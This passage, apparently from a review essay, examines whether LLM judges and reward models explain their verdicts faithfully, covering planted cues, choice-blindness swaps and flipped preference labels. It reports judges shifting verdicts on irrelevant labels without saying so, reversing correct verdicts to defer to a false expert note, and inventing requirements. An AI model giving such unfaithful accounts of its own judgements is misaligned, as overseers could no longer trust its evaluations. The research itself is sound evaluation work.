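| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

The acknowledgement rate covers every justification, whether or not the label changed the verdict. A rate of zero is still easy to interpret, because it means no justification for a shifted verdict mentioned the label. Qwen's result for education is also fairly clear. At least 74 of its 100 verdicts flipped, and 26 of its 200 justifications (13 percent) mentioned the label. Even if each of those 26 came from a different flipped pair, at least 48 flipped pairs had no justification that mentioned the label.

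On the factual questions, two judges were exceptions to the pattern. Gemma mentioned the date in 46 percent of its justifications and Qwen in 57 percent, yet their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points. They mentioned the author's education more often, in 58 and 76 percent. These figures don't show whether the judges mentioned the date in the pairs where their verdicts shifted. Gemma's 92 mentions of the date could cover all 37 of the shifted pairs implied by its net rate, or none of them.

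The ethnicity results show that a mention alone is poor evidence that a label affected the verdict. Gemma named the ethnicity label in 25 percent of its ELI5 justifications and Qwen in 46 percent, but the label had no consistent effect on their verdicts, with net shifts of 0 and −3 points. No justification mentioned the gender labels, but those labels had little net effect on any judge, so leaving them out doesn't count against any of the judges.

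The paper contrasts closed commercial judges, which almost never named a label, with open-weight ones, which sometimes did. That contrast comes mostly from Gemma and Qwen, since Llama is also open-weight and never named the date. Acknowledgement differed more clearly by task. Averaged over all judges and labels, the acknowledgement rate was 10 percent on ELI5 and 2 percent on the stories, even though the shift was larger on the stories, at 23 points compared with 18. One possible reason is that a date seems relevant to a factual answer, which can go out of date, but sounds odd as a reason to prefer a story.

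### What newer judges do

All of those judges date from 2024 or 2025. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested nine kinds of cue on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two other models from 2026, with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison. Their main measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that a cue changes minus the share that change when the researchers resend the same prompt.

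The excess from swapping the order of the answers was 37 and 21 points for the two older judges and at most 6 for the newer ones. Claiming that most people preferred one answer no longer had a clear effect on any of the 2026 judges, and neither did attaching famous model names. But rewriting an answer in an emotional tone still changed verdicts, as did adding an invented citation to the better answer. Across all tests, the average excess was 8.7 points for GPT-4o and between 8.6 and 11.3 for the newer judges. Some of the changed verdicts may be sound, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear and an implausible citation is a reason for suspicion.

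In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that can run code or query a database to check whether another AI system completed a task. The cue was a false note stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Each judge assessed each task three times without the note and three times with it, and the majority verdict from each set counted. In the worst combination of judge and dataset, the note overturned 40 percent of the verdicts that were correct without it. A milder note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the work, overturned about 10 percent.

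One task was to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge checked the database and passed the work with 99 percent confidence. With the note, it ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates the migration was completed successfully". It then failed the work, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The verdict is wrong, but the explanation is faithful because it gives the actual cause of the verdict.

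In another case, the task was to write three different, non-empty editing commands. The judge found that the work met every stated requirement. It then invented another requirement to fit the note, marking the work down because two of the commands were too trivial for the "spirit" of the task.

A panel of three models sorted the harmful flips by cause. In 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge reached the right conclusion and then reversed it, as in the database case. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped checking early. The sorting doesn't show how often judges acknowledged the expert's influence, since a judge can reverse itself without naming the expert. Lukassen and colleagues didn't count mentions either. There is good evidence that planted cues still change current judges' verdicts, but much less evidence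 about how often those judges admit it.

In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge in the note that an error was present had far more effect than asking it to check for one. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length, which suggests that the judge was responding to the claim of an error rather than to the extra sentence.

### Evidence before the verdict

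If a justification comes after the verdict, the judge can fit its reasons to a choice it has already made. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a protocol that puts the evidence first. Their five judges, open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** labels give the source of each summary, either a language model ("LLM") or a traditional summarising program ("TradML").
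- **Flip:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no useful information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the correct ones and can revise its verdict.

In most experiments the same language model wrote both summaries, so one of the "true" labels was false. Using the same model kept the summaries nearly equal in quality. Two people each checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 of them ties and the other 92.

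In the evidence-first protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text that supports each note, and cannot edit them afterwards. It then scores both summaries using only the notes, and the total decides the verdict. After the labels were corrected, judges using this protocol revised 5 to 22 percent of their verdicts, depending on the model. Judges that gave a direct verdict revised 76 to 85 percent. Asking judges to reason through the same four criteria without locking their notes hardly helped, and they revised 76 to 82 percent.

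The paper reports no confidence intervals, but that is a minor problem for this result. With 1,000 comparisons, the sampling error on each rate would be about 3 points at most, and the gap is more than 50 points.

A more serious problem is what the direct judges responded to. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 they preferred summary 1, which was labeled LLM under Truth and TradML under Flip.

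| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the judges favoured whichever summary carried the LLM label, the last column should be below the first, but it is well above it for every judge. Either the presence of labels pushed these judges towards summary 1, whatever the labels said, or the labels were not actually swapped. The paper describes the result as anchoring towards the labelled side in one passage and as movement against the misleading cue in another.

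The paper's main score hides the size of such movements. It is

label anchoring = L / (L + O + T),

where L is the movement towards the verdict the label favours, O the movement towards the opposite verdict and T the movement into ties, with each counted only if positive. The direct judges never called a tie, so a judge that changed one verdict in 1,000 towards the label would score 1.00, the same as one that changed 500.

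The revision figures are also hard to reconcile with the counts. Mistral chose summary 1 every time under both Truth and Flip, yet it revised 76 percent of its verdicts when the correct labels replaced the flipped ones. Being told of a correction, or getting a second chance to answer, may have caused many of those revisions, much as asking "Are you sure?" changes exam answers. A null control would be to ask for a second verdict without changing the labels.

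Ties could also explain part of the protocol's success. Without labels, the evidence-first judges called 82 to 94 percent of pairs ties. That is usually correct for these pairs, but a judge that called everything a tie would never change its verdict, so it would look perfectly resistant to labels. Ties don't explain all of the success, because judges reasoning through the four criteria also called 71 to 84 percent of unlabelled pairs ties but abandoned most of those ties once labels appeared, while the evidence-first judges kept theirs. The test lacks a positive control, such as pairs in which one summary is clearly better, to show that the evidence-first judges can still recognise a better summary.

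The measure of how much the explanations changed looks wrong. For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the researchers turned each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated

drift = (1 − cos θ) / 2,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. They report drifts of about 0.75 to 0.81, which imply cosines between −0.50 and −0.62. The two explanations would have to point in nearly opposite directions, which is implausible for two short texts defending the same verdict on the same summaries. If the researchers left out the division by two, the cosines would be about 0.19 to 0.25, still low but possible. In the paper's other experiments the drift is only 0.08 to 0.28. The higher figures are not good evidence that labels made judges rewrite their explanations.

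Brown and colleagues tried a related remedy on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a checklist that made the judge derive the task's requirements itself and cite an observation for each one. The checklist reduced the share of correct verdicts that the false note overturned only from 18 to 16 percent. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced it to 5 percent, but also lowered the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30 to 12 percent. Where a label carries no useful information, the simplest remedy is to remove it before the judge sees the answers.

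### Is silence about a cue a false explanation?

A judge can omit a label without writing anything untrue. The prompt in *The Silent Judge* asked for a brief explanation of "why this response is better", considering correctness and clarity. Being written in 2025 does not make a response clearer, so a judge could reasonably leave the date out. If one response is clearer and the other more complete, the judge can truthfully praise whichever it chose.

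The omission still matters to anyone who reads the justification to learn what produced the verdict. Each answer's merits were the same before and after the swap, so they cannot explain why the verdict changed. They may have contributed to both verdicts, so the justification may be incomplete rather than invented. The judge that made up a requirement about trivial commands did worse, because the reason it gave was false.

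A fairer test would ask the judge directly whether the label affected its choice. If a judge whose verdict follows the label answers no, its explanation is false and not just incomplete. As a control, the researcher should also ask about labels that had no effect, since a model may agree to any influence the questioner suggests. Gemma's and Qwen's remarks about ethnicity show that judges will discuss a label that makes no consistent difference.

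### From planted cues to ordinary verdicts

The planted cues are often artificial, since a judge's prompt would not normally say that an answer dates from 1950. Chua and Evans list artificial tasks as a main limitation of their study, and the changing results for DeepSeek-R1 show that whether a model acknowledges a cue depends heavily on the cue and its wording. The rates in these experiments therefore do not measure how often ordinary justifications are unfaithful. A chain of thought that leaves out a cue can also still be useful. Young cites an argument by the evaluation group METR that a model's thinking can be informative even when it is not faithful.

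Ordinary comparisons contain cues that should not decide the verdict, such as length and order. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels only 46 percent of the time, even with the effect of order cancelled out. By editing activity inside 41 judges, the researchers also located pathways that carry the biases towards position and length.

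Researchers can study justifications without planting a label, by changing a property that every answer already has. Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two summaries with redundant text. Between 30 and 55 percent of the direct judges' explanations used wording that matched the cue, compared with 15 to 26 percent under the evidence-first protocol. Acknowledgement is harder to define for length than for a date or an author. A judge that chooses the padded summary and calls it "more detailed" refers to the length that swayed it, but presents that length as a merit.

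## Swapping a choice and asking for the reasons

A judge that leaves a label out of its explanation may still be giving true but incomplete reasons. Swapping the choice is a stricter test, which psychologists developed for people. The researcher lets someone choose answer A, presents answer B as their choice, and asks why they chose it. If they give a reason that fits only B, it can't explain why they chose A.

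### Defending a face they had not chosen

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other woman's photograph instead.

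People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 percent. Including swaps they identified in a later interview, they detected at most 26 percent. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would have spotted such a swap. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

Some of the reasons were clearly false. One person who had chosen a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair, which only the woman in the swapped photograph had. Other reasons described the woman originally chosen. Someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they chose her because she smiled. A reason such as "a nice face" fitted both women. The reasons people gave after a swap were as long, detailed and confident as their reasons for genuine choices, so nobody could have identified the false ones by their tone.

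*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the effect as widely replicated, including in consumer choices, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

### Noticing without saying so

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version of the test with 64 people, then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. By this measure, people had noticed 135 of the 206 swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned the swap.

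Most of that evidence comes from colour photographs with varied content, where people later identified 115 of 138 unmentioned swaps. With black-and-white faces, the material closest to the 2005 study, they identified 20 of 68. About six of those 20 could be guesses, given how often people picked unswapped pairs. But the memory test also misses some swaps that people noticed, since they identified only 53 percent of the face swaps they had mentioned at the time. Some choice blindness with faces therefore probably remains, but failing to mention a swap is by itself poor evidence that a person missed it.

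Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap, but they knew what they had chosen and were doing what the task seemed to require. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for those pictures.

Noticing can also depend on outward signs. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect movement.

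### Annotators and swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people on the kind of judgement that developers use to train reward models. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. After a choice, the next page sometimes showed one answer, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify choosing it. For four of each person's pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Wu then had language models trace where each justification came from, and people checked the results.

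| Justification | Cases out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Described the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too general to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu reports that 91 percent of swaps went undetected, but only the 42 justifications that described the swapped answer are clearly reasons for a choice the person hadn't made. One of them praised a "clear list of steps" that appeared only in the swapped answer. The 69 justifications that described the original choice may well be faithful. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original choice as reporting the swap, and under that rule Wu's detection rate could be as high as 43.5 percent.

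### Fifteen LLM judges

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen LLM judges, using 200 pairs of answers. Each judge gave its preference with reasons. With that reasoning still in the conversation, the user replied as if the judge had chosen the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response B"). Another language model decided whether the judge corrected the user or accepted the false statement. Nine judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 percent.

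When Wu then removed the reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. The rise was statistically significant in only four of the fifteen judges, though the paper's abstract describes a general surge from near zero to over half. Wu used a strict threshold to correct for making fifteen comparisons, so the test may have missed smaller rises in some of the other judges.

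Wu concludes that the judges detect swaps by matching text, not by monitoring themselves. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations very well. A person can remember a choice without a written record, but a language model's record of an earlier turn is the conversation itself. Removing the reasoning therefore removes much of the evidence that any judge would need to check the user's statement.

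### Social pressure

In a separate condition, the user correctly stated which answer the judge had chosen, said the other was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. Almost all the judges switched to the other answer. Because of a coding error, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B were put under the same pressure but also told something false about their choice, so only the results from the other thirteen judges show the effect of pressure alone.

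Giving way to pressure is a different fault from choice blindness. The user doesn't misstate the judge's earlier choice, and a judge that changes its verdict can truthfully explain the new one. But if the judge changed its verdict only because the user objected, an explanation that cites only the new answer's merits would be unfaithful, like the justifications that left out a planted label.

### Compliance or a false account

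A judge that accepts a false statement about its choice may be complying, like the people who gave reasons for the wrong picture because they thought the experiment required it. Its remarks about answer B can be true of B even though they don't explain its verdict. The researcher could then ask, as Grassi and colleagues did, which answer the judge originally chose. If it still names A, it was complying with the user. If it names B, its account of its own choice is false, although it may be repeating the user's claim.

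The judges' resistance is equally hard to interpret. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, showed Qwen3.5-27B a worked answer to an exam question, followed by a note recommending a different option. A correct worked answer removed most of the effect of a wrong note that gave no argument, whether the prompt presented the answer as the model's own or as another participant's. A wrong worked answer cut the share of errors that a correct note fixed from 80 to 23 percent. Wu's judges may likewise have kept their choices because an argument for those choices was still in the conversation, rather than because they recognised the argument as their own.

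*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that ownership did matter. Models tended to keep an earlier answer presented as their own, but when told that it came from another model, they changed answers about equally often whether the earlier one was visible or hidden. The results may differ from Ni's because Ni's prompts included a full argument, which can persuade a model whoever wrote it.

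Models show little sign of recognising their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four reasoning models that someone might have edited their chains of thought. The models generally detected the edits only slightly more often than chance. They did about as well with other models' chains, which suggests they were spotting odd text.

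Models can also give false accounts when no user suggests one. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 models were writing their answers. The models reported a substitution in fewer than 0.1 percent of their replies. After one swap, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for a word it hadn't chosen, explaining, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.'" Cetoli also found that all 19 models became less certain of the next words after a swap, and takes this as a sign that they registered it internally. But an unrelated word would make any text harder to continue, whoever had put it there.

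*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test that rules out compliance more directly. The researcher asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in the reply with a random word. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. The researcher then repeated the conversation, but while the model processed the original sentence, added the internal activity that represents the random word. The model called the word an accident less often, and in the published examples it invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

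The conversation was identical in both versions, so a wish to agree with the user can't explain the difference. Adding the activity after the filled-in reply had no similar effect. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, a dependence that text matching alone would not produce. The effect appeared only at certain layers, and the experiment used just 50 pairs of sentences and words, so it shows that such a mechanism can exist but doesn't measure how often models use it.

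### Training on flipped labels

Wu's third experiment tested how unreliable preferences affect a reward model. Wu flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the preference labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two models on the altered data, DeBERTa with 86 million weights and Gemma-2 with 2 billion. The usual check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Wu also measured the reward margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other's.

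The two measures respond differently because of the formula that links scores to preferences. As Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, set it out, a reward model r implies that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, where

log(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B).

If p is the probability before any flips, then flipping a random fraction s of the labels changes it to

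p′ = ½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2s).

If s is below ½, p′ stays on the same side of ½ as p. A reward model that fits the flipped labels perfectly still ranks A above B, so its accuracy stays the same, but its margin shrinks. The table shows this calculation for a pair with p = 0.8. The last column gives the accuracy DeBERTa actually lost.

| Labels flipped | p′ | Margin | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
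| 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 17.4 points |

In this example the margin halves when 22 percent of the labels are flipped. Wu estimates that it halved at 16.3 percent for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy hardly changes until about 30 percent of the labels are flipped. At 50 percent, the labels are random and accuracy falls sharply.

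Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. With 30 percent of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 20.4 percent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by 4.5 points, about 12 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and 8 percent from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points would also rank some pairs differently, and comparing them would be the natural null control.

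Shen and colleagues had already found that accuracy usually holds up until 30 to 40 percent of labels are flipped, because the models' probabilities move towards 0.5 without crossing it. Their results don't support Wu's tentative suggestion that larger models may tolerate more flips. With 30 percent of labels flipped on HH-RLHF, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights kept 79 percent of its peak accuracy, while models with 350 million and 1 billion weights kept 89 and 90 percent.

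Other studies agree about the extreme case. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a standard reward model fell to chance when 50 percent of the labels were flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model still scored 76 percent on a benchmark when half of its training labels were random, and fell to about chance only when all of them were. These results are compatible because a random choice between two answers is right half the time, so randomizing half the labels flips only about a quarter of them.

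Wu's flips also add to errors already in the data. Wu puts these at 10 to 15 percent, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39 percent. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with Wu's results if the errors are random. Even a perfect model would then match only 61 percent of the test labels, but DeBERTa fell 17.4 points to roughly chance, so it started at about 67 percent.

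### What happens in best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu used a separate model to judge the quality of the picks. Picks by the reward model trained on the original labels scored 0.335 higher on the judge's scale than random picks. Picks by the one trained with 50 percent of labels flipped were essentially no better than random, yet the scores it gave them kept rising with N.

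Those rising scores are unsurprising, because the highest of many numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few, whatever they measure. A developer who watched only the reward model's scores would still see what looked like progress.

A smaller margin harms best-of-N only if the order of the answers changes. If every score difference shrank by the same proportion, the same answer would still come first. But the order is more likely to change when the useful differences shrink and other influences, such as length, remain. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them flipped.

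Results could differ under reinforcement learning, which Wu did not test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can produce worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the correlation between ranking accuracy and the real improvement after training stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy tested. Accuracy is therefore a weak check even when the labels are good.

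Developers can't use the 91 percent from the human experiment to estimate how many labels will be wrong. Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, when an ordinary annotation system would already have stored the original choice, so a person who defended the wrong answer would not have corrupted any label. Real mistakes also may not be random. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a training method designed to handle noisy labels did worse than the standard method it was meant to improve on when 20 percent or more of the labels were flipped in favour of shorter answers.

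## Reward models and the reasons they give

Flipped training labels can damage a reward model without much effect on its accuracy. Similarly, a reward model can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. The way to test those reasons depends on the kind of reward model.

A scalar reward model reads a question x and an answer y and returns one number. For problems with a right answer, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong et al., 2025) defines the ideal score as the probability that the answer is correct, P(y is correct | x). A process reward model scores a worked solution step by step. After step k it estimates P(steps 1 to k are correct | x), so a low score at step 5 seems to mean that the reasoning has gone wrong there. A generative reward model writes a critique and then a verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists the explanations in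 these critiques as one advantage of generative reward models.

Only generative reward models produce reasons that a researcher can edit. With the other two kinds, the researcher has to change the input and see how the score changes.

### Scoring a solution without its question

Xu and colleagues ran this test on reward models for mathematics. They sampled 32 solutions to each question, cut or altered part of the input, and measured how much each score rose or fell. Removing the question changed the scores less than any other cut, while removing everything except the final answer changed them most.

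Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores a lot, especially on GSM8K. Pairing the solution with a different question had only a moderate effect.

The next test checked whether these changes affect which answer the reward model picks. A language model with 7 billion weights wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model with 1.5 billion chose one. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

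| What the reward model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% |
| Full solution without the question | 66.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it solves the problem. The evidence is mixed. Choosing with the full input gained only 2.1 points, so the test had little room to show a loss. A worked solution also tends to repeat the question's numbers, so someone who reads "16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars" can check most of the work without seeing the question.

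Changing the numbers in the question had a large effect on the score, as it should with a good reward model, because the old solution is wrong for the new question. Swapping the question had a moderate effect, which is more worrying. A solution to a different problem is almost always wrong too, so the score should have moved at least as much.

### Stress tests of process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, compared how two process reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, score edited solutions. Some edits, such as rephrasing a solution or making it wordier, should not change the score. These edits act as a null control, and they changed most scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other edits should lower the score sharply, and the two models failed on different ones.

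| Edit | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | Score usually fell by about 0.8 | Score hardly changed |
| False assumptions added to the reasoning | Score fell, but weakly | Score fell by 1 in some cases and hardly at all in many others |

The difference may come from what each model learned to estimate. Skywork estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, which depends on the question. Qwen checks for the first wrong step, and a solution to another problem may have no step that is wrong in itself. A high Qwen score is therefore closer to a sign that no step looks wrong than to a sign that the reasoning solves the problem. A developer who judges reasoning by either model's score will miss some bad solutions, and which ones they miss depends on the model.

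Tiwari and colleagues go further and call such models fluency detectors. These edits alone don't establish that, since rewording hardly changed the scores. A direct test would rewrite correct reasoning in clumsy prose and check whether its score fell.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions with edits that should not affect whether a solution is correct. The edits padded solutions with restatements, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, and added words such as "clearly". Padding raised the Qwen model's score by more than 10 percent in 47.6 percent of cases. Reordering did the most damage to another model, Math-Shepherd, lowering the correlation between its scores and correctness by 0.15 from a starting value of only 0.38.

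Padding can raise a score by simple arithmetic if the reward model averages its step scores. With k original steps averaging r and m added steps averaging r′, the change is

(m / (k + m)) × (r′ − r).

Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, for an average of 0.70. Adding two restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.80 but leaves the minimum at 0.3, because the bad second step is still there. This may be why Tiwari and colleagues, who used the lowest step score for Qwen, found that wordiness barely affected its scores. The two studies also use different thresholds for counting a change, 10 percent in one and 0.1 in the other, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.34 would count only in the first.

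The reordering result needs more caution. People who checked a sample of the edited solutions judged 11 percent of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 4 percent of the padded ones. If the filtering missed other invalid solutions, some of the lower scores after reordering were justified.

### A correct verdict with the wrong reason

Generative reward models seem to offer a solution because they state what they are judging. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the hope that a model that has to name what matters in each comparison will learn to analyse the comparison properly. But developers usually reward only the verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a comparison has just two possible verdicts, so a model can easily write a worthless critique and still reach the correct verdict, and training then reinforces both.

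*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for cases where a reward model prefers the right answer but gives the wrong reason. In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A offers sympathy and a short bulleted list of advice. Answer B explains the anxiety in clinical terms and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers A, but the reason it gives is the bulleted list, while the reference judgement prefers A for its empathy.

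The measure is

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with misaligned reasons / all correct verdicts.

A rationale counts as aligned if it identifies the decisive points in the reference. On HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with human preferences and comments, the reward model RRM-32B gave the correct verdict for 74.7 percent of pairs, but 59.0 percent of those verdicts came with misaligned rationales. It therefore gave both a correct verdict and an aligned rationale for only 30.6 percent of pairs (0.747 × 0.41). Other models with similar accuracy gave aligned rationales much more often.

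| Model | Correct verdicts | Misaligned reasons among them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 chat | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's first place is hard to interpret because it also wrote the reference reasons and graded every match. For HelpSteer3, it based the reasons on people's comments. The study's other two benchmarks include only verdicts, so Gemini was given the preferred answer and had to justify it, using minor points such as tone if it found no important difference. When it judged one of those benchmarks, PPE-Preference, without seeing the verdicts, it agreed with them on only 62.7 percent of pairs. For many of the other pairs, it therefore had to justify a choice it would not have made.

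People checked Gemini's grading on 53 cases and mostly agreed with it (F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). All 53 rationales came from Qwen3-14B, so the check could not show whether Gemini favours reasons like its own. A comparison may also have several good reasons, and a model is counted as misaligned if it gives a good reason that is missing from the reference. Lai and colleagues accept this in principle but reply that strong models rarely miss the reference reason. GPT-5's misalignment rate of 11.7 percent is better evidence for this than Gemini's 5.6 percent, since Gemini may favour its own reasons. I doubt these problems could account for most of the gap between 11.7 and 59.0 percent, but the exact rates depend on one model's judgement of what mattered.

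### Do better reasons make a better teacher?

Lai and colleagues trained copies of the same 8-billion-weight model using two reward models with almost identical accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Across the reward models tested, performance after training correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of verdicts that were right for the reference reason, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with plain accuracy. Much of that difference depends on one model, RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models, whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations work out to 0.81 to 0.92 for the first measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Checking reasons still seems to help predict performance after training, but six models are too few to show by how much.

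Training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but it also raised the rate of misaligned reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Rewarding a verdict only when its reasons also matched the reference lowered that rate to 29.2 percent.

### Counting the human reasons a model finds

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare a model's reasons with a list drawn from human comments. GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 comments into separate points, and the researchers kept pairs with three to seven of them. Each model under test lists five reasons before its verdict. Another model then matches the two lists one to one, so that a single broad remark cannot count several times. Their measure is

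rationale consistency = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / hₖ, with k running from 1 to N,

where N is the number of pairs, hₖ is the number of human reasons for pair k, and Sₖ is the total score of the best matching, with each match worth between 0 and 1.

One user asked for adverts for a product called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. The human list had four points:

- Answer A never names the product;
- its hashtags are out of place in an advert;
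- it exceeds 100 characters;
- Answer B leaves out the required idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose B, as people had. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which promised adverts under 100 characters. This explanation matched none of the four points, so it scored 0. o3 noted the missing name, the broken limit and B's own omission, which matched three of the four points, so it scored 0.75.

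The best of the 19 models averaged only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. This score isn't directly comparable with Gemini's 5.6 percent of misaligned reasons, because spurious correctness depends on whether a rationale includes the decisive point, whereas for rationale consistency it is checked against every point on the human list. There is also no human ceiling for the 0.4, meaning the score one person would get against another person's list. In a second set of 350 creative-writing pairs, the researchers dropped 143 because the three annotators disagreed, so that ceiling is probably well below 1.

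Here too, training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons in which the model praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. When the researchers multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching human reasons, consistency rose to 0.37. A model trained this way scored 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, while one trained on verdicts alone scored 75.7 percent.

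Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with bad reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, that term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals, but nothing in these results suggests such pretence.

### Agreement with a reference is not faithfulness

Both measures compare a rationale with reasons that somebody else considers good, without testing whether the rationale produced the verdict. If the reward model in the presentation example did choose answer A for its bullet points, its rationale was faithful but its judgement was poor, and spurious correctness would count the case as a fault. A model that chose A for the bullet points but wrote about empathy would pass, even though its explanation was false.

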